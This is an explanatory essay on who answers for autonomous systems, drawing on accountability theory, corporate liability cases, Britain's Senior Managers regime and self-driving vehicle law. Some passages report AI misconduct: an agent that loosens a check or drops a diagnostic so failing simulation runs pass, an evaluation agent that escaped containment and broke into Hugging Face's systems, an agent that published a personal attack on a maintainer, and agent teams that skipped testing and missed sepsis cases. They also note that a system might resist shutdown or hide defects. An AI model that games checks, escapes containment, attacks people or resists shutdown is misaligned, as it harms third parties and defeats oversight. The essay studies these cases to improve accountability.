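# Who Answers for an Autonomous System: Human Accountability from Sponsoring Institution to On-Site Operator

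## What it means to answer for an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person deciding each one. Examples include a laboratory robot that picks its next experiment based on the results of the last, a cargo ship that steers around other vessels, a self-driving car and a software agent that edits a company's code. A run is one bounded operation of such a system, such as a single experiment or one leg of a voyage. A campaign is a series of runs that people approve together, under one goal and one set of limits. Every run involves somebody who paid for the system, somebody who allowed its use and somebody who switched it on. When a run goes wrong, each of them may have a plausible reason to blame one of the others or the machine.

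The word "autonomous" encourages the last of these moves. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, distinguish two meanings of it. Engineers use it for a system that works without a prompt at each step, while moral philosophers after Kant use it for a rational being that can give itself moral law, which no current AI system can do. If a software agent deletes a company's live database, attributing the loss to its "autonomous behaviour" leaves out the people who defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its deployment.

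### Accountability

Accountability is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone entitled to question it, judge it and impose consequences. This definition follows *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by the political scientist Mark Bovens, who wanted a test for whether European Union officials were accountable. Bovens calls the party that must explain itself the "actor" and the party it answers to the "forum". Either can be a person or an organisation.

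The definition is deliberately narrow. A company that publishes its accident data is transparent, but nobody has held it to account unless a specific body examines the data and can question the company about it. A regulator that gives orders in advance is exercising control, whereas accountability looks back at what the actor did, although people who expect to explain themselves later do tend to behave accordingly. Scholars disagree about whether the definition should include consequences, and some would require only reporting and debate. Bovens includes them because, he argues, the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. The consequences need not be punishments, since many ombudsmen obtain redress without being able to impose a penalty.

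Bovens identifies at least five kinds of forum that public bodies face: elected politicians, courts, inspectors and auditors, professional peers, and the clients or interest groups their work affects. These forums want different information and apply different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. After a robot accident, a court will ask about legal duties and fellow engineers about good practice, and an answer that satisfies the court may not satisfy the engineers.

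### Responsibility, blame and liability

"Responsible" is a looser word. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", adapting a scheme by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In its fictitious worked example, a crewless cargo ship loses its link to the remote operator on shore and switches to autonomous mode. Salt covers the ship's camera lenses, its software fails to classify a crewed vessel ahead in time, and the two collide, killing several of the vessel's crew.

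Causal responsibility means only that A was a cause of O, not necessarily the sole or main one. People, machines and storms can all be causes. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Both the salt and the lost link pass this test.

Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that go with a position. The ship's owner, for example, has a duty to maintain the cameras even if nothing ever hits the ship. Such a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the available support and compatible with the person's other duties. A machine can have tasks but no moral or legal duties.

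Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished. In the common-law tort of negligence, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Crimes normally require a guilty state of mind as well as an act. However, liability can exist without moral fault, because some regulatory offences do not require a guilty state of mind and an employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong.

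Moral responsibility has two stages. First, an outcome is attributable to a person who helped to cause it, could in practice have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen it. Second, that person is to blame only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another. Porter and colleagues call this second stage "moral accountability", using the word differently from Bovens. The remote operator in their example could not send a steering command over a dead link, so they are not to blame for failing to send one, but they might be to blame for not raising an alarm with the other ship.

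A person can be accountable in Bovens's sense even if none of these questions has been answered. A forum may summon someone who did not cause what happened, because that person can explain it or holds a senior post. The person's account may also satisfy the forum, as when an operator shows an inspector that the link was down and the inspector accepts it.

### Sponsor, project lead and operator

The people behind an autonomous system usually fall into three layers: sponsor, project lead and operator. The sponsor is the institution, such as a university, hospital or shipping company, that funds, owns or licenses the system and in whose name it operates. It decides whether to have the system, what to spend on staff and maintenance, and whom to put in charge. The project lead authorises the system's use, sets its operating limits (the conditions and actions within which it is approved to act)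 and can withdraw it. A principal investigator in a laboratory and the master of a ship hold versions of this role. The operator works on site or at a remote console and starts, watches, stops and validates runs. Validating a run means recording a judgement that it was fit to start or that its result is fit to use. In a small laboratory, one person may well do two of these jobs.

People in each layer delegate authority to those below, who then explain how they used it. Bovens finds the same pattern in parliamentary government, where voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers and ministers to civil servants. Everyone in the middle is a forum for the people below and an actor before the people above. A project lead, for example, questions the operator about last night's run and then explains the campaign to the head of department. The sponsor is the lead's principal, the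 party on whose behalf the lead acts, and the lead is in turn the operator's principal.

Developers and suppliers are outside this chain. The firm that built the robot takes no orders from the project lead, and its duties come mainly from contracts and from the law on negligence and defective products. In the ship example, the vessel's manufacturer, the sensor maker, the communications provider and the firm behind the collision-avoidance software all have such duties. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes the traditional division of responsibility between maker and user. The manufacturer answers for the result if a machine departs from its specification; otherwise, the person who put it into operation answers, because the manufacturer handed over control by explaining in the manual what to expect.

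In this hypothetical case, a fire breaks out in a university's self-driving chemistry laboratory, where software plans experiments and robots carry them out. The project lead had approved a temperature limit that was too high. The night operator had approved a run without checking it. The university had let the emergency stop fall into disrepair, so it would not have worked if pressed.

### The responsibility gap

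Matthias thought that learning machines would break down the old division between maker and user. He argued from the premise that people are justly responsible for something only if they knew the relevant facts and had control. A learning machine changes its own rules of action while it works, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict, even in principle, what it will do. Society will not give up such machines, because they do work that simpler programs cannot. Matthias concluded that there will be a responsibility gap, in which some harms occur for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

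Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable cost to the business. The manufacturer could not have foreseen that wait. Nor was it a programming mistake, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias does not see human checking as a general remedy. For example, a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images is most useful in places that have no pathologist to check its results.

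Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, applies the problem to war and adds the moral premise that a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks who could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the buyer of the risk, and the more autonomous the aircraft is, the less they could predict or control its choices. The officer who sent it out did not pick the target. The aircraft cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Since none of them can properly be held responsible, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

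The main reply to both arguments is that people chose to use the machine. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) considers treating the system as the means a regulated company chose for carrying out an activity, so that the company's people remain responsible for it. Sparrow had already considered a military version, in which an officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target and is responsible for them when they do. Sparrow accepts the comparison if a weapon's autonomy is no more than unpredictability, but rejects it if the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer would then be answering for something else's decisions. The second case requires autonomy in something like the philosopher's sense. The artillery comparison fits the machines people operate today rather well.

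Matthias's version of the argument is harder to answer, because it needs only unpredictability. Matthias thinks a person must be able to predict the particular act, and dismisses statistical knowledge (say, that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance) because it does not guarantee against error. Negligence ordinarily requires less foresight. The project lead in the laboratory did not need to know which reaction would overheat, or on which night, but a competent chemist would know that a limit set too high will sooner or later let a dangerous reaction through.

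Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the argument, and much of the gap closes once they are separated. Strict liability can make a company pay for harm that it could not foresee. The company can also explain why it put an unpredictable machine to work, which is all that accountability requires of it at first. The gap remains for a smaller class of harms, those that no careful person could have foreseen even in kind, and blame for these would indeed be unjust. Societies already live with such cases. Matthias gives the example of a technician who loses a Mars rover down a hole in a sandstorm while steering it by radio with a twenty-minute signal delay; nobody is at fault, and everyone shares the cost.

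Some writers would close even the remaining gap. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that the holder of a prestigious office agree in advance to bear responsibility for whatever the machine does. Consent makes the burden fairer but gives the volunteer no more control over the machine. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a mirage because an AI system cannot bear any responsibility, so all of it stays with designers, deployers and operators. But the machine's inability to bear responsibility does not establish that some person bears it. Sparrow starts from the same premise and concludes that the gap is real.

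A more radical proposal is to make the machine itself a defendant. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) notes that a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach, and suggests that courts might likewise seize the operating funds of an AI agent that has outlived its owner. This could compensate a victim, but it would not provide a person who could justify having put the agent to work. A laboratory backed by a university also has little need for such an arrangement.

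### The problem of many hands

The main difficulty in the laboratory fire is dividing responsibility, not foresight. The lead, the operator and the university each did something wrong, and each can point to the other two. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He observed in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that many officials contribute in different ways to what a modern state does. If each is responsible only for what he or she brought about knowingly and without compulsion, it is hard to ascribe the result to any of them. Thompson rejected the two customary solutions of placing all responsibility on the person at the top or spreading it over the whole group, since both ignore what each individual did.

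Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996 and later restated it with colleagues. Their paper, *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), sets out four levels at which it arises. First, no single person in a software company makes all the decisions about a product. Second, separate teams write its parts and borrow code from outsiders. Third, the finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable. Fourth, the program depends on hardware, and after an accident investigators may struggle to tell whether the code, the machine or the connection between them failed. Machine learning adds contributors, since a laboratory can build on a model that another firm trained for general use. Nissenbaum also noticed that the most conspicuous cause of an accident often lies some distance from where people made the decisions; in the fire,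 that cause is the operator's approval of the run.

Thompson (2017) replies in *Designing Responsibility* that one can find responsible individuals more often than people suppose, provided that one rejects certain excuses. One such excuse is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which would excuse everyone involved if it excused anyone. Ignorance is an excuse only when it is not itself negligent. An executive who did not foresee a subordinate's particular mistake can still be responsible if mistakes of that kind were likely, and the same standard counts against Matthias. It also helps to be exact about the outcome, since several people could be responsible for the fire but only one for the temperature limit.

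Thompson concedes that even after a forum has assigned every individual fault, the faults may add up to much less than the harm. Thompson would therefore make particular people responsible in advance for overseeing how an organisation works and correcting it, so that they must answer for failing to do so. Bovens lists four options for a forum. It can hold to account the organisation as a legal person, its head, any member at random, or each person in proportion to what he or she contributed. Bovens thinks the last is morally the most adequate, but courts often prefer the first because it spares them from finding out who did what. This leaves open how far named people must also answer when an organisation is held to account.

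Assigning the three layers before a run begins partly remedies both problems. It has people make decisions where they can foresee the consequences, such as when choosing a temperature limit, and it settles who is responsible for each decision before anyone has a motive to deny responsibility. But the layers must be assigned to people with real control. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a person who lacked the authority, information, tools or time to intervene has been held responsible merely for being nearby.

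### Questions after the fire

The project lead can ask the night operator what passing a run was supposed to involve and why the check did not happen. A safety inspector might ask the same operator how many runs they had to pass in a shift, whether anyone had shown them what to look for, and whether they knew about the emergency stop.

The lead owes an explanation to the head of department, the inspector and, less formally, other chemists. It should cover where the temperature limit came from, whether anyone else reviewed it, and whether the night operator was meant to catch an error in the limit itself or only to confirm that the run stayed within it. If the lead relied on advice from the robot's supplier, the university can take that up with the supplier under the contract.

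The university answers to the safety regulator, the research funder and, if someone sues, a court. It can speak only through people, so the regulator, funder or court will have to ask for whoever knew the emergency stop was broken, whoever could have ordered its repair, and whoever let the laboratory keep running at night without it.

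## Why an institution's accountability needs named people

The case for naming individuals rests on three premises: an institution acts only through people, deterrence and explanation both need someone who expects to be questioned, and an institution can pay a fine without anyone in it changing their decisions. If these are true, a forum must be able to reach particular people inside an institution to hold it to account.

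Naming a person leaves the institution liable for the damage and does not make that person guilty. After the laboratory fire, for example, a named head of laboratory safety might show that they had asked for the emergency stop to be repaired and that the finance office had refused to fund it. The inspector would then know to question the finance office next.

### Whether an institution can be responsible in its own right

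Peter French argued in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979) that a company is more than the people through whom it acts. Every company has what he called an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart and rules that settle which decisions count as the company's. French imagined three executives of the Gulf Oil Corporation who must decide whether to join a uranium cartel. They read reports from their staff and vote. Each may have private motives, but if the vote follows the company's procedure and serves its policy, the company has a reason of its own for joining. French concluded that a company can act intentionally and therefore bear moral responsibility.

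Christian List and Philip Pettit developed a more exact argument in *Group Agency* (2011), based on the fact that a group's judgements can differ from those of its members. Suppose a safety committee of three will allow night runs without an operator only if the fire detector is reliable and the reactions are stable.

| Member | Is the detector reliable? | Are the reactions stable? | Allow unattended night runs? |
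|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer | Yes | No | No |
| Manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both conditions but rejects what follows from them. List and Pettit had earlier proved that this problem is not limited to majority voting. No procedure that gives members equal weight, and settles every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone, can guarantee consistent answers for every combination of opinions. A committee can stay consistent by voting only on the two conditions and accepting whatever follows. It will then allow the night runs, even though two of its three members think it should not.

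List and Pettit argue that a group can bear responsibility when it faces a morally important choice, can judge what is at stake and controls what it does. They add that the members of a group may each have a good excuse for a harm. If nobody can blame the group either, people will have an incentive to organise themselves so that everyone always has an excuse.

One example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The assistant bosun who should have shut the doors was asleep, but managers ashore had also rejected requests from masters in the fleet for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. The official inquiry found a "disease of sloppiness" throughout the company. The company's manslaughter trial still collapsed in 1990, because English law then required proof that at least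 one very senior individual was guilty, and the evidence did not support a case against any of them.

The case gives two reasons not to rely on individuals alone. Blaming the man who was asleep would not have fixed the missing light, and the company went free because its guilt depended on finding a guilty director. Parliament later passed the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which lets a jury convict an organisation of a gross failure in how it managed its activities without convicting anyone who worked there.

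The rival view is that only individuals hold responsibility, often jointly. Miller (2025), a philosopher writing about autonomous weapons, defines a joint action as one in which each person intentionally does their own part, correctly believing that together they will achieve a shared end. In Miller's example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be planting a bomb, analysts confirm it from a drone's video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Miller holds each of them responsible for the death, jointly with the others. The institution's rules can distribute role responsibility differently, for example by making the commander alone answer for the strike. The operator still bears moral responsibility, despite the commander's authority, because the operator chose to fire.

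In practice, the two views are fairly close. Miller accepts that there can be grounds for prosecuting an institution if they rest on the joint responsibility of its members, including members who merely failed to stop or report the others. Commanders could then face heavier punishment than subordinates. The views still differ on harms for which every member has a good excuse. List and Pettit can blame the institution in such a case, whereas Miller's account seems to leave no basis for doing so.

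Even if List and Pettit are right about those cases, a responsible institution still needs people to account for what it did. If the safety committee's approval leads to a fire, the inspector has to find someone who can explain that the committee voted on each condition separately, and someone with the power to change that procedure. The premise that institutions act only through people therefore holds for accountability, but it does not show that those people bear all the responsibility.

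### What the expectation of questions changes

A scientist whose simulation keeps failing may be tempted to loosen the check that energy is conserved, which would let the run finish but hide the error in the physics. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, uses this example to explain how accountability works before an accident. The scientist knows that colleagues may review the work and that misconduct could lead to a loss of standing or of access to the computer. This knowledge affects the decision as the scientist makes it.

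An organisation that is accountable for an autonomous system still needs named people to set the system's permissions, checks and records before a run starts. Some might argue that regulating the organisation is enough, since nobody expects an autopilot to be accountable, and courts and regulators deal with the firms that build and use it. DeBardeleben accepts much of this argument, because organisations decide whether to deploy a system and how much authority to give it, and liability makes them decide more carefully. But without that preparation, liability takes effect mainly after the damage. If the organisation has not said who must do the work, each department is likely to think it is another's job.

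DeBardeleben gives no measurements of deterrence, however, and concedes that its pressure is often weak and not always fair. Deterrence should work best on deliberate shortcuts such as the loosened check. It does little to prevent slips that people never notice, and people who expect punishment for slips have a reason to hide them. Fear of blame can therefore prevent the explanation that accountability is meant to produce.

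Many safety managers respond with a "just culture". Hardy's *The blame game* describes this as a culture in which staff can report errors and near-errors without blame for honest mistakes, but still answer for wilful violations and gross negligence. A night operator who misread a display would explain what happened, and the laboratory would change the display. An operator who routinely passed runs without looking at them would face consequences. Both would know in advance that somebody might ask them to explain their actions, which is all the premise requires.

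A large enough fine does change an institution's behaviour, even though the people who made the decision don't pay it and may have left by the time the regulator imposes it. A company pays with its shareholders' money, and a public university pays with money meant for teaching and research. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell explained in 1993 that a firm which must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to discipline the employees who might cause it, so the penalty reaches individuals through their employer. This works less well when the harm is very large, because the worst an employer can usually do is dismiss someone. Polinsky and Shavell argued that in such cases it may be worthwhile for the state to penalise employees directly.

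A fine on the institution may be enough if the institution can tell whose decisions mattered and is willing to act on what it finds. If the university kept no record of who was in charge of maintaining the emergency stop, it could pay the fine and still not know what to change.

### Why the system cannot take the person's place

An autonomous system is often closer to the harmful act than any person, but it cannot answer for what it did. DeBardeleben attributes this to an "accountability asymmetry," in which the consequences of an action fall on the people and institutions around the system, while the component that selected the action has nothing at stake.

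The paper's main example is an AI agent assigned to rescue a failed campaign of physics simulations. It can read the error logs, change the settings and resubmit the runs. It might get them to finish by loosening a tolerance or dropping the diagnostic that shows something is wrong. Afterwards, engineers can retrain the agent, take away its tools or shut it down. These repairs are useful, but the agent had no career or reputation to protect when it chose the shortcut. Greater foresight alone would not help either, because an agent whose developers trained it to get runs finished might correctly predict that a looser tolerance will hide a fault and choose it anyway.

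DeBardeleben thinks developers could in principle build a system that cares about consequences. But he notes that most deployed systems have no lasting preferences about their own future, and that any continuity between their tasks usually comes from the surrounding software. A system with a strong interest in its own survival might also resist shutdown or conceal defects to keep its authority.

An incident in July 2026 shows how easily people look to the machine for accountability. During an internal OpenAI evaluation of hacking ability, an AI agent escaped its test environment through an unknown vulnerability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agent took over several days. No person directed each action, but OpenAI's staff had told the agent to pursue advanced exploits, reduced its tendency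 to refuse such requests and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben objects to saying the agent went "rogue" because, on the available evidence, it was still pursuing the objective it had received.

Miller reaches a similar conclusion on different grounds. Many institutional roles consist partly of moral duties, and Miller holds that a machine cannot recognise a moral reason or act for the sake of one. Nor can machines share responsibility as the drone crew does. If robots replaced both the analyst and the operator, the firing robot would depend on the other's identification of the target, but the identifying robot would do its work whether or not anything fired, so the two would have no common end. The legal personhood of companies is a poor precedent for robots, because people make up a company and their actions are its actions. DeBardeleben's argument is stronger because it takes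 no position on whether AI systems are conscious, whereas Miller's depends on contested claims about machine minds.

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) proposes 20 conditions, in nine categories, under which nobody can be accountable for an AI system. It draws on an analysis of 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. Some of the conditions apply when a machine is the only party in view. "Sanction incapacity" means that the party at the centre of a complaint cannot be sued, fined or imprisoned, and "moral incapacity" means that it cannot understand blame or learn from punishment. Other conditions concern the people involved, such as the problem of many hands, or a person who is formally responsible but has no authority over the system.

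They then applied their list to OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. An OpenClaw agent had offered a change to the code of matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. The agent had a blog and accounts under a human-seeming identity, and the person who ran it could not be identified for more than a week. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments took the agent's side.

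The count of 17 deserves little weight, because Nguyen and colleagues applied their own checklist to three public documents and had no other system for comparison. The case itself is more informative. They describe accountability as unachievable "regardless of effort", by which they mean under the existing arrangement. If the platform had changed that arrangement by requiring every agent to carry the name of the person running it, the maintainer would have had somebody to complain to on the first day.

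### Company officers in American law

The responsible corporate officer doctrine lets American prosecutors charge individuals behind a company's offence. The doctrine began with *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran a small firm that bought drugs from manufacturers and repackaged them under its own label. Some were adulterated or misbranded. The jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree about the company, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. The offence did not require knowledge of the fault. The majority held that it extended to everyone with a "responsible share" in the unlawful transaction, and left prosecutors, judges and juries to decide who had one.

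*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the doctrine to a much larger organisation. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, wrote to Park, and found rodents again on a second visit. Park said he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates. But the inspectors had written to him earlier about a similar problem in Philadelphia, so he had reason to doubt that the arrangement worked. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction. The prosecution had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so. An officer can argue in defence that he was powerless to prevent the violation, since the law does not demand what is "objectively impossible".

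Park's fine was $250, but later penalties have been heavier. Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an Iowa egg company behind a large salmonella outbreak in 2010, pleaded guilty as responsible officers. They said they had not known the eggs were contaminated. In 2016, an appeals court upheld their prison sentences of three months each.

The doctrine supports naming people only if they had the power to change what happened, because the Court required authority as well as a title. It does not give prosecutors a general power over people who run autonomous systems. Dotterweich, Park and the DeCosters had all broken a food and drug statute that imposes strict liability, and other uses of the doctrine also depend on what the particular statute says. Critics, including the dissenters in 1943, have objected that the doctrine exposes people to criminal conviction without personal guilt. That objection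 would be stronger if the product at fault were a learning system that behaves in ways its makers did not foresee.

### Britain's Senior Managers regime

British financial regulation assigns responsibility in advance. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that top bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. The regime's two regulators are the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England.

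Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists what he or she answers for. Banks and other large firms must also keep a map showing how these responsibilities fit together, so that gaps are visible. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager in charge of that area, but it must prove that the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament first enacted a version that put the burden of proof on the manager, but replaced it in 2016. The current rule is milder than the American doctrine because a manager who took reasonable steps is not liable for the breach, even if the steps failed.

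The regime's most relevant case for autonomous systems began in April 2018, when the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 because he had relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready without doing enough to test them. The case shows that a person can answer for a technical system somebody else built, because the fault lay in the checking of the supplier, which was Abarca's job.

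The first such penalty came in 2018, when the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. By the time of Abarca's fine, seven years after the regime began, the regulators had imposed only a handful on senior managers. The small number could mean either that the regime deters misconduct or that the regulators seldom enforce it.

Official evaluations tend to support the first reading, but their evidence is weak. When the Prudential Regulation Authority surveyed firms for its 2020 evaluation, about 95 per cent reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. But the firms were giving their regulator an opinion of its own rules, and there was no comparison group outside the regime. A 2019 review of banks by the Financial Conduct Authority found that senior managers took their accountability seriously, but that many firms could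 not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business.

More recent reforms have aimed to make the regime cheaper. In July 2025, the Treasury consulted on reducing the number of senior posts that need a regulator's advance approval and on removing from statute the rules for certified staff below that level. The regulators also proposed to let firms report changes to the statements of responsibilities in batches. Batching would save work, but a regulator might hold an out-of-date statement when something went wrong. None of the proposals would abolish the statements. The Financial Conduct Authority has said that a firm's use of AI falls within the responsibilities its senior managers already hold. The law on self-driving vehicles has adopted a related device, the nominated individual.

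### A name for every decision

Management advice on AI agents now often includes naming a person to be accountable for them. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of experts whether governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that 72 per cent of the 29 who responded agreed or strongly agreed, 17 per cent disagreed or strongly disagreed and 10 per cent were neutral. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned that talk of agents deciding things makes it easier for firms and governments to launder responsibility. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed that such governance will fail, and Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought it might be acceptable when the stakes are low. The survey collected opinions from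 a small group of experts and did not test which arrangements prevent accidents.

The article that accompanied the survey recommended naming a person to be accountable for every decision. It also recommended governing the whole system, including its developers and the company that deploys it, so that responsibility remains shared. SmarterArticles sees a tension between the two, because naming a person is much easier than governing a system well, and a court or newspaper will look for the name first. A firm might therefore stop once it had named someone, leaving the blame to fall on an employee with little power over the system.

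The advice is also impossible to follow literally. No person could have decided each of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face intrusion, so naming someone as responsible for each would be false. People can decide which tools an agent may use, what limits apply to a campaign and whether a run should start. Naming who made those decisions would extend accountability well beyond the person at the console and cover much of the work of governing the whole system.

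An experiment with AI agents offers some evidence on why a single name might help. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of a project manager and eight coders that all ran on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers asked for a program that caught at least 95 per cent of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They had made it impossible to do both, to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

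Teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for programs built by one agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would miss patients, or to fix the problem when they did notice. They often treated the problem as outside their own part of the work.

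The researchers told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program, but this did not close the gap. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help either. Making one coder the safety lead, with responsibility for the finished program and permission to change any file, worked better. Across the models, this raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points over an ordinary team, and more testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for roughly three quarters of the gain. Results varied between models, and the most reliable remedy combined the lead with a written safety specification. On a second task, recommending news articles, a lead alone helped less consistently, and the link with testing, noticing and fixing was weaker.

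This clearly resembles the university's three departments, each assuming that another is looking after the emergency stop, but it is only an analogy. The safety lead had no job to lose and expected no inspector, so the experiment cannot show whether accountability deters people. It does suggest that part of the benefit of naming someone comes from giving one party a clear task, whether or not that party faces consequences. People may respond differently, since a human safety lead can be too busy to test the program or reluctant to challenge a senior colleague, and might be blamed for a failure. Srinivasan and colleagues also let their lead rewrite any part of the program that it thought unsafe. A person named on a university's safety form has that kind of power only if the university grants it.

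## What the sponsoring institution owes and who speaks for it

Before an institution can fairly expect project leads and operators to answer for an autonomous system, it has to supply what they need and cannot obtain for themselves. It also has to name someone who can tell a regulator truthfully whether it did so. If a university named a head of laboratory safety who had no budget, no staff and no power to close the laboratory at night, an inspector who questioned that person after a fire would learn little about why nobody had repaired the emergency stop.

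### What only the institution can supply

The sponsor has to provide money, staffing, maintenance, training, insurance, authority to stop the system, and truthful reports to regulators. Some of these duties are ordinary employment law. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to keep equipment safe and to provide instruction, training and supervision, so far as is reasonably practicable. The university would owe its night operator these legal duties even if a chemist, rather than the system, had chosen every experiment.

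Most of the other items depend on money. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a licensing scheme for self-driving vehicles that is meant to admit only companies of "good repute" and "good financial standing". A company short of money has a reason to put off replacing a worn sensor, and the technician who reports the wear cannot pay for a new one. Maintenance also covers software and security. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed a rule, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, companies would have to keep intruders out of their buildings and networks, and record mechanical faults and inspections.

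The same proposal would limit working hours. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, a guide from a company that trains drone pilots, puts the maximum at 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with ten consecutive hours of rest in every 24 and one day off a week. The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2025), which represents more than 11,000 companies, objected to fixed limits and wanted each company to propose limits suited to its own flights for the FAA to accept. That would be more flexible, but companies would have the first say over how tired their staff may become, even though they would have to pay for any extra staff.

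NBAA also objected that ground handlers and cargo loaders would have to study airspace classes and the effects of weather, even though some of them work for other firms. A loader probably does not need to know airspace classes. But a badly loaded drone is dangerous whoever employs the loader, so a sponsor's duty to train people must extend beyond its own employees.

Insurance pays the victim before anyone settles who was at fault. Under a 2018 British law, the insurer of a self-driving vehicle compensates people injured while the vehicle was driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was to blame. Most British employers must also insure against injuries to their staff. Without such cover, an injured colleague might have no one to sue except a project lead or operator.

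A sponsor can easily give an operator authority to stop a run, but it can also easily undermine that authority. An operator with a working stop button may still hesitate if stopping will ruin a week of experiments and the project lead has complained about earlier stops. The sponsor can put in writing that an operator needs no permission to stop a run and will not be penalized for a stop made in good faith. The sponsor also needs someone above the project lead who can halt a whole campaign.

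Regulators depend heavily on what companies tell them. Under the FAA's proposal, companies would report unplanned landings, losses of control, flights into unauthorised areas, security breaches and any damage above $500. Most of these reports would be due within ten days, and reports of security problems within 96 hours. An operator may know about only one bad landing, so only the company can see when the same fault has occurred in twenty of its drones.

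Lawmakers in Britain, the United States and the European Union have each devised a way to identify a person who answers for the institution. None of these schemes was fully in operation in early December 2026, so there is no record yet of how well they work.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The Act divides a driver's responsibilities between two kinds of company. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the vehicle's manufacturer or the developer of its software. This company has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. To pass, the vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching it in order to intervene immediately. After a crash, the company would therefore struggle to argue that a remote employee should have braked. A public register records which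 company has this role.

If a vehicle makes a journey without anyone inside who could take over, a licensed company must oversee it. The Act calls this company, rather than a person at a console, the "no-user-in-charge operator". It is generally responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey, such as a breakdown. One firm could hold both positions.

Other vehicles will drive themselves for only part of a journey, such as a stretch of motorway. While the vehicle is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for how it drives, including for dangerous driving. They must still be awake, fit and qualified to drive, and they remain responsible for matters such as insurance, roadworthiness and children's seat belts.

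The vehicle can issue a "transition demand" for the user-in-charge to take over, which starts a set period of warning. Ministers must write the authorisation requirements to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that this period is long enough and that the vehicle deals with the situation safely if the person does not respond. The immunity that began when the user-in-charge gave up control ends when the period runs out, and they become responsible again.

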